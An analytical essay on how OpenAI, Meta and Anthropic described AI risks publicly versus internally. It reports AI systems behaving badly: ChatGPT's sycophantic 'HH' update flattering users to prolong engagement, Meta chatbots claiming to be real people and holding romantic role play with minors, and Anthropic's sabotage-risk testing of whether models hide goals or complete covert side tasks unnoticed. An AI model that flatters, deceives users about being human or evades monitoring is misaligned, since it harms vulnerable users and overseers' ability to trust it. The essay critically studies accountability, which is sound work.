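Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They learned that OpenAI called the update HH internally and that it was one of a handful of candidates that had scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. The table compares the accounts of its release.

| Account | Effect or fault of the update | Doubts before launch | Evidence in favour of launching |
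| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's post, 25 April | Better intelligence and personality | None mentioned | None given |
| OpenAI, 29 April | Too much weight on short-term feedback | None mentioned | None given |
| OpenAI, 2 May | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | Good offline evaluations and A/B results |
| Employees, November 2025 | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked | The team in charge of tone found HH too eager to flatter and prolong conversations | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |

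In the last two accounts, good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts, but the accounts differ on how specific those doubts were. OpenAI wrote in the post-mortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article places this before the launch but gives no date. Both statements could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack and used vaguer words in its formal feedback. OpenAI did acknowledge that staff had discussed the risk "for a while". But if the people who approved HH had seen the Slack discussion, the phrase "slightly off" badly understated the warning.

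The other difference concerns what OpenAI meant by "positive signals". Four employees said that users who had HH were more likely to come back each day. In the post-mortem, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but it explained this launch by saying that users liked the model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update when daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said it pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable defence, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Readers of the post-mortem would have wanted to know whether the return rate had helped HH win.

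OpenAI described the version it restored, known internally as GG, as "more balanced", which was probably true in comparison with HH. But Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the reporters, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback was therefore itself a release decision, and neither of OpenAI's posts explained the trade-off between reducing sycophancy and keeping those gains.

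The post-mortem also presents one lesson as newer than it was. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". Such use may well have grown, but staff had worried about emotionally vulnerable users since 2020, when another company, Replika, was using OpenAI's technology for chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT caused them. In March 2025, before HH, Altman received a wave of emails from people who believed the chatbot understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into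 it.

The clearest evidence of a usage target comes from after the update. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This shows how much growth mattered to OpenAI that autumn but doesn't establish why anyone approved HH in April.

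### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for weeks. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI had also given the model contradictory rules, to continue conversations about self-harm but not to encourage self-harm. Adam died two weeks before HH came out, so it can't have contributed to his death, but GG had been in use since late March.

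Other plaintiffs make stronger allegations about the launch. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of testing into a week. It quotes an employee saying that OpenAI planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe. That quotation matches an anonymous source's words in the *Post*'s July 2024 article, so it doesn't independently confirm the article. The *Post* reported a week of testing and a date set by OpenAI's leaders, but not that Altman had overruled anyone or that the tests should have taken months. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation and adds Sutskever's and Murati's complaints about Altman's honesty. Those complaints bear on his credibility but don't show what he decided about GPT-4o.

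OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In its formal answer, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), it said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. This argument concerns the cause of his death and does not explain why OpenAI chose the launch date.

The cases were still at an early stage in late 2026. In February, a judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the California lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In August, the new judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Plaintiffs generally obtain most of a company's internal documents after this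 stage.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also allege that it used sycophancy to manipulate users and increase engagement. The states' main claim depends more directly on whether what OpenAI told the public matched what it knew, whereas the private injury cases depend largely on whether the product was defective and caused harm. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so having eight of them adds little evidence.

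### Whether the post-mortem was candid

Courts apply the *Chenery* rule only to government agencies, but an outside observer could use it to discount any new argument in the post-mortem that defended the launch. OpenAI, however, published the post-mortem to explain a mistake. It disclosed that testers had raised doubts, a fact that outsiders could not have known and that plaintiffs could now use against the company. Employees later gave the reporters much the same reason for the launch. The favourable A/B results were therefore very probably an operative reason for the launch rather than one OpenAI invented afterwards.

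The explanation was also convenient, because the update had obviously failed by 2 May and a misread test was one of the less embarrassing causes that OpenAI could offer. Describing the decision as a choice between good data and a few people's impressions makes the launch look like an honest mistake. If the people who approved HH had read a clear warning about sycophancy and gone ahead because HH brought users back more often, each sentence in the post-mortem might still be literally true, but the account as a whole would be a rationalisation. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI was candid about its process but vague about the two most damaging points, the content of the warning and the importance of return rates.

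Internal records could settle both points. The Slack channel would show when Model Behavior first used the word "sycophancy" and whether anyone who approved the launch had read it. The A/B results for all the candidates would reveal more than those for HH alone. If users liked another version just as much but returned to it less often, the choice of HH would suggest that return rates were decisive. Drafts of the two public explanations would show whether OpenAI had removed a mention of either point.

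The plaintiffs' claim about Google's role in the 2024 launch depends on messages from the people who set the date. The claim about rushed testing depends more on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to rate GPT-4o medium risk. OpenAI described the recommendation in the system card but did not date it, so outsiders can't tell whether the group made it before 13 May.

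## Meta's internal rules for chatbots and what it told the public

Outsiders know about GPT-4o largely from employees' memories, but in Meta's case a reporter obtained the company's written rules for chatbots. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and offers their users an assistant called Meta AI and thousands of chatbot characters, some of which act as companions. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters described an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should accept when building and training these products. Five months later, a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico made public some messages Meta employees wrote in early 2024, around the time the company released its companion chatbots.

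### What the rules allowed

The document ran to more than 200 pages. According to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, it recorded the approval of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist. The standards set the limit of what the company would tolerate, and Meta noted in the document that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

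One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The sample dialogue for romantic role play with a minor included physical intimacy. Chatbots could also tell children that they were attractive, including an eight-year-old in one example, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta offered its AI products only to people aged 13 and over, yet its rules covered younger children. Markey also raised this oddity in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*.

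The rules also allowed chatbots to give false medical information, because Meta had no policy requiring accuracy, and did not prohibit them from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, described the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man whose mind had declined after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while rushing to catch a train to the city and died after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death.

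### The strength and limits of a written rule

This document is unusually good evidence, even compared with others from the time of a decision. Meta wrote it to tell its own workers what to accept, so a misleading version would have defeated its purpose. Several departments had approved it, whereas an email from an alarmed employee shows only what one person thought. Meta also wrote it before any reporter asked about it, and later confirmed that it was authentic. Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best available guides to how AI systems "can be expected to behave".

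Meta argued that the text of the rule was a mistake. Because the rule was in writing, Meta couldn't dispute it by offering a different recollection, as an OpenAI employee could when anonymous colleagues said the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o.

The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots did what it allowed. A chatbot may rarely give a response that its rules permit, and it may give one that they forbid. *The Wall Street Journal* found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with users of any age, but reporters who look for such failures can't show how common they are.

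NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, cited internal Meta tests in which the company's chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time. That figure is the worst result, and companies often design such tests to provoke bad answers. A violation rate also depends on what the rules forbid. Suppose a chatbot turns romantic in 30 of 100 test conversations with a 14-year-old, and sexually explicit in another five. Its violation rate is 5% if the rules forbid only explicit talk, and 35% if they also forbid romance. A company with permissive rules can therefore report a low violation rate for a chatbot that most parents would find unacceptable.

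The document also doesn't show why Meta approved the rule. The people who signed off may have wanted teenagers to spend more time with the chatbots, or they may never have read that page, just as QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft of the standards and said the Senate inquiry intended to learn who had approved them and how long they had applied. The drafts would be the most useful, since they could show when someone added the rule and whether anyone objected.

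### Meta's explanation

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them in August, and declined to provide the revised document. It kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults.

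Stone's statement contradicts the standards. If Meta's policies banned what its training rules allowed, its workers had conflicting instructions, and the training rules were the ones that defined acceptable chatbot responses.

Someone seems to have written the rule deliberately, though a mistake is possible in a 200-page document. A drafting error would more likely be a stray example than a general rule with sample dialogue and a separate limit for children under 13. *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (Nusca, 2025) describes changes that the company made in April 2025 after the press exposed its chatbots' sexual conversations, yet the rule stayed in the standards until August. This may have been carelessness, but by then people at Meta knew that the subject needed attention.

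### The messages from early 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the dangers of its social media to children. The state later sought records about Meta's chatbots. According to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025), Meta argued that the chatbots were irrelevant and that it could not produce the records in the time left, but the state won access at a hearing on 7 November 2025. Meta then asked the judge to bar any mention of chatbots from the trial. In Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026), Mark Lemley, a law professor who had once defended Meta, called requests of this kind "quite aggressive" but said Meta might have had a specific reason for them.

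The state's excerpts became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that safety staff objected to building companions for romantic and sexual conversation. They worried especially about adults creating romantic characters under 18. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that it sexualised minors.

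Over the next two months, colleagues recorded what they understood Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to have decided.

| Issue | What staff wanted | Zuckerberg's position, according to colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults creating romantic characters under 18 | Block it | Block it |
| Sexually explicit conversations with minors | Some safety staff opposed sexual and romantic companions in general | Block them for at least younger teenagers |
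| Conversations with adults about sex | A more restrictive policy | Allow "racier" conversation |
| Parental controls to turn the chatbots off | Employees "pushed hard" for them | Reject them |

The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The messages support this allegation on parental controls, but Zuckerberg apparently agreed with the staff on romantic characters under 18.

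His reported position on explicit conversations did not rule out non-explicit romantic ones, and possibly did not rule out explicit ones with older teenagers. In March 2024, two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow people under 18 to use. Their discussion is the best evidence against Stone's explanation that the rule was an error, since it suggests that Meta was planning romantic chatbots for minors more than a year before Reuters asked about the standards. It is not proof, because the reported messages don't link that work to whoever wrote the rule.

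Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also had doubts. He worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations, and asked whether Meta wanted the products "to be known for" that. He expected a public backlash, so his objection was at least partly about the company's reputation.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". The state's lawyers did choose the excerpts, which include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. The evidence on parental controls is especially indirect, because it comes from an employee who wrote that managers in the AI group had refused the controls and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg. Managers sometimes cite the chief executive to end an argument, and the fuller exchange might show that he only postponed the controls or rejected one version of them.

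But Stone also used the excerpts to defend Zuckerberg, saying they clearly showed him directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters under 18. Meta's evidence for those directions was second-hand too. If Meta accepts colleagues' notes that favour Zuckerberg, it needs a specific reason to reject the others.

The messages contain less about motive. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted the "narrative" to emphasise "general principles of choice and non-censorship". Employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two people said that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for introducing companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Zuckerberg may have both believed in free choice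 and wanted more engagement. The word "narrative" suggests that the meeting dealt partly with how to present the policy, but the summary doesn't show that the principle was a pretext.

These messages also don't support the separate claim that Meta overruled safety staff to release Llama 4, a family of AI models. Meta released the models in April 2025, more than a year after the dated messages, and Reuters' account of the filing doesn't mention Llama 4. The claim is unproven without a document or an established news report to support it.

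### What Meta told parents

KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the evidence would show the company's "longstanding commitment to supporting young people". The spokesperson cited Teen Accounts, which have built-in protections, and tools that help parents manage their teenagers' experiences.

Meta did offer these protections on its social media. But the spokesperson did not mention that, according to Meta's own employees, the company had refused two years earlier to let parents turn off the chatbots. The spokesperson had some reason to leave chatbots out, because the lawsuit was mainly about social media. Still, a parent could easily have assumed that the tools covered chatbots too. Later that month, Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to AI companions entirely until it could build a new version.

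### The verdict and the judge's order

New Mexico's trial against Meta began on 2 February 2026. The state's lawyer, Donald Migliori, told jurors in his opening statement that Meta had misrepresented its safety to the public while knowing internally that young people's safety was not its priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. In March, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

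The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jurors calculated the penalty. They had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used Meta's social media platforms because they hadn't been properly informed of the risks, or wouldn't have used them if they had been. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The calculation treated an omission as serious if it changed what people did. But the verdict didn't cover Meta's chatbots, so it doesn't establish that the company deceived anyone about them.

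Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. He found that its failure to give users accurate and accessible information had contributed to the harm.

Meta had pointed to its published reports on how often people broke its platform rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that these reports measured how well Meta detected problems, not how common the problems were. A teenager could not have used them to judge the risk of sexual exploitation. Users also had trouble finding the reports, because neither the sign-up process nor the website's home page linked to them directly.

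Biedscheid discussed chatbots briefly. He wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended. He thought the company should have expected misuse. The standards make Meta's surprise even harder to understand. Until August 2025, these training rules treated romantic conversation with a child as acceptable, so a teenager who started one was doing something Meta's staff had planned for. The judge did not discuss the standards in his passages on chatbots or decide why Meta had approved them.

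The judge ordered Meta to prevent people under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) noted in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the company had no deadline for introducing the changes. Meta said it would appeal and keep defending itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts".

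## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports in full and public versions

Anthropic publishes much of its internal risk assessment, whereas Meta's chatbot rules became public through a leak and a lawsuit. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026 and removed some passages from the public versions. It let METR read some of the withheld material, so there is independent evidence of what the public versions left out.

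Anthropic had tried the format the previous autumn. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe. Two other colleagues and METR reviewed the pilot, and Anthropic published both reviews with it.

### From draft to public version

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the drafters of a risk report may revise it in response to their colleagues' comments. Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together with those comments. Anthropic promises to publish the report but has not promised to publish the comments, so the public may not see them.

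Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a system card with each model. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already assessed, the company must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

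Anthropic's policy allows it to remove text for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting business secrets or people's privacy, and keeping dangerous information from those who would misuse it. Since July 2026, the policy has required the company to disclose every redaction in the public version, usually with a brief reason. Anthropic had already done this in February, when it published one appendix as a heading with no text. Readers can take disclosed omissions like this into account.

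In the July revision, Anthropic also narrowed its promise of unredacted reports from all regular-clearance staff to a group of at least 200 employees. It explained that some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely, especially as the company grew.

That is a sensible reason, but the change weakens a check on the public version. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. The executives, the board or the trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. According to the policy, many employees will have read the full text and can object if they disagree. Employees outside the group of 200 or more can no longer compare the full and public versions.

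### Marginal risk and the dropped commitment to pause

Each report must include a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company has to give a reason for going ahead, which a good test result doesn't provide because it only removes a reason to stop.

A company might argue that other companies' models already impose the same risk. Suppose five companies sell models that would each help a terrorist equally well. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another, so each company could truthfully say that its marginal risk was close to zero. Only a joint withdrawal would reduce the danger, and no company could arrange that alone.

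Anthropic's policy allows the company to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that a model adds little to the risk competitors have already created. The company must still acknowledge when the model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If it relies partly on this argument and considers the industry-wide risk high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy does not specify who decides when the argument plays a "major role", so the executives may effectively decide whether they need the approval of the board and the trust.

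Similar reasoning led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. Earlier versions of the policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, even if that meant pausing. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans it expected to carry out regardless of competitors, and recommendations for the industry that it would not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

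Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It deserves some credit for explaining the change in advance, since a company that abandons a promise during a race is harder to believe. But the old commitment would have mattered most when keeping it meant falling behind, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. Every other developer could use the same argument, and if they all did, none would pause.

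The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause that is optional.

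### The February report

The February report covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, mostly by examining Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic took sabotage to mean a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
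| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, limited ability to hide them, internal safeguards |
| Automated research and development | Very low | The model was far from able to do all the work |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Strong safeguards on the more capable models |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model could not yet help well-resourced groups |

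The ratings for automated research and new weapons rest on arguments that the model isn't capable enough to cause these harms. The rating for known weapons depends heavily on safeguards, so it holds only if the safeguards are running wherever people can use the model.

Anthropic then justified continuing at all by arguing that being at the frontier lets a company provide public benefits it otherwise couldn't. Such a company, it said, can put extra effort into uses such as medicine and education, and its models give it credibility when it advises governments. It can also work out how to make safety measures cheap enough for a competitive company to use, in the hope that other companies will copy them. Anthropic's examples included its discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and its support for California's SB 53.

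Competitive position is therefore one of Anthropic's stated reasons. At OpenAI, much of the evidence about competition came from private emails and from interviews in which Sutskever added to what the company had published. If an Anthropic executive wrote in an email that the company must stay ahead of OpenAI, that would not contradict its public account, which already includes that aim. To show that the stated reasons were a pretext, a critic would need evidence that the executives wanted the position for its own sake, for instance that they would have continued even if they had expected none of the public benefits.

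Anthropic wrote that it did not want to preserve its position "at all costs". It also acknowledged that its own progress can speed up the rest of the industry. It called this a meaningful caveat to its findings of low risk, but said the effect was hard to quantify. In one short paragraph of a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It added that it might have to rely more on the argument from benefits if the risks rose.

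### METR's check on the redactions

Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic had published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It explained in its policy updates that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an older threshold for automating research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR applied four tests to the redactions:

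- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- Balance: whether Anthropic had fairly weighed its own legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and thought the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little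 downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

This is good evidence that the five redactions did not conceal a different verdict. It is weaker evidence about the report as a whole, because METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included other information it shared only privately. For example, Anthropic published results from a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers of the public report would not have known to make either adjustment, because it didn't mention these problems or mark their omission with a redaction.

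METR agreed with the overall rating of very low but not negligible, though it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It was unsure about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and several minor ones. Their agreement gave Anthropic a general veto over publication of the review. Anthropic did not use it, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive information.

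### The survey of sixteen employees

METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic's standard tests were no longer much use, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on many of them. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the tools around it.

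Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this standard. But as METR noted in its sabotage review, three had originally answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they either had a different standard in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in the model's system card but left them out of the risk report.

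METR revealed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. METR called the summary inaccurate. It wanted Anthropic to report that 15 people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and that one had given no direct answer.

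The survey's design matters more than the one missing answer. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result whether all 16 people thought the chance was 1% or 40%, and a 40% chance would not support a rating of very low.

The survey also encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic explained at the start that it would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so someone who had wrongly ticked "unlikely" would not have been asked to reconsider. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even a polite follow-up can bias a survey if it corrects mistakes in only one direction,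 which is the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about in safety cases.

METR also thought Anthropic had set itself too easy a question. A model that ran every experiment while humans chose the research direction would not have fully automated AI research, but it could still speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own test results and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey summary, and recommended that readers use the first.

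When Anthropic released the model, it did not yet have evidence from months of public use. That evidence is a good reason to believe the model was safe, but by the *Chenery* standard it can't make up for flaws in the February report's reasoning. Anthropic had given METR other internal evidence that suggested a lower risk, including examples of the model's mistakes, so its private case was stronger than its public one. METR still did not find the private case sufficient without outside evidence.

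### The August report and the correction to February's

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. It repeated this explanation in the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

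Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the explanation hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. Anthropic had separately given a "low" rating to the risk that someone would deliberately build bad aims into a model. The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so Anthropic couldn't justify rating it "very low" even if every other argument succeeded. He would have been inclined to rate the risk as medium, but noted that Anthropic had no strict definition of these labels. Without one, readers can tell that the company has become more worried, but not by how much.

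The correction to February's rating for chemical and biological weapons was more embarrassing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological requests did not run on the platforms contractors used to give Anthropic feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used another model to search these exchanges, had staff read the most suspicious ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse. It considered the gap very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

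Anthropic had published the February report while the gap was still open, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely. That conclusion is right, because the gap was evidence about the company's ability to notice failures as well as about one set of filters.

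Comparing the internal and public versions of the February report would not have exposed this problem, because Anthropic had overlooked the platforms in its own assessment and both versions would have contained the same mistaken reassurance. The Nimrod's engineers had at least listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, whereas Anthropic had not listed this one.

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one. He thought Anthropic had revealed several mistakes it had not been forced to disclose, and that they were no worse than he would have expected. He noted that Anthropic called the failures it described a "representative sample", so there were others. His favourable judgement depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst ones.

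The report also revealed "Model 2", an Anthropic model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz could only guess at the reasons, suggesting that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors advance.

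Anthropic's staff use Model 2. The company reviewed the model before wide internal use and began with a limited deployment where controls were better. According to Mowshowitz, this kind of review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. The public now knows that the review took place, but not what the participants said.

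### Claude's review of the report

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the section on misalignment. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published the result as part of the report.

According to The Next Web, Claude began by acknowledging its conflict of interest as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the section candid and largely faithful to the internal record, but criticised several points:

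- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It relied on a method for keeping certain material out of the training data, but that method had failed repeatedly.
- Some of the tests had leaked into the training data, which can make a model's results less informative.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of one incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how well the models were aligned. Claude argued that the company could have published a more abstract account.

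Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report without doing so.

The review is weak evidence that the report was sound. Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish. If Claude models did have hidden aims, a favourable review by one of them would be worth very little. Twenty-four minutes would also be a short time for a person to examine such a record, though a model can read much faster.

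The criticisms are more credible than the praise because they went against Anthropic's interests, yet Anthropic published and accepted them. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic also supported the criticism about training data by admitting that it had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude. Claude had much wider access to internal discussions than METR described having for its reviews, and it looked for the kind of omission that METR had not assessed.

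The disagreement over the rating is a clear difference between the internal and public accounts. The main text gave a single conclusion and a reason for it, but did not mention that senior staff had disagreed. The odd statement that the arguments probably still supported "very low" may have been a compromise, but only the internal discussion could confirm that. The omission mattered because the rating rested on judgement, and readers would reasonably trust a contested judgement less than a unanimous one, although leaving out disagreements is common in official documents and often harmless.

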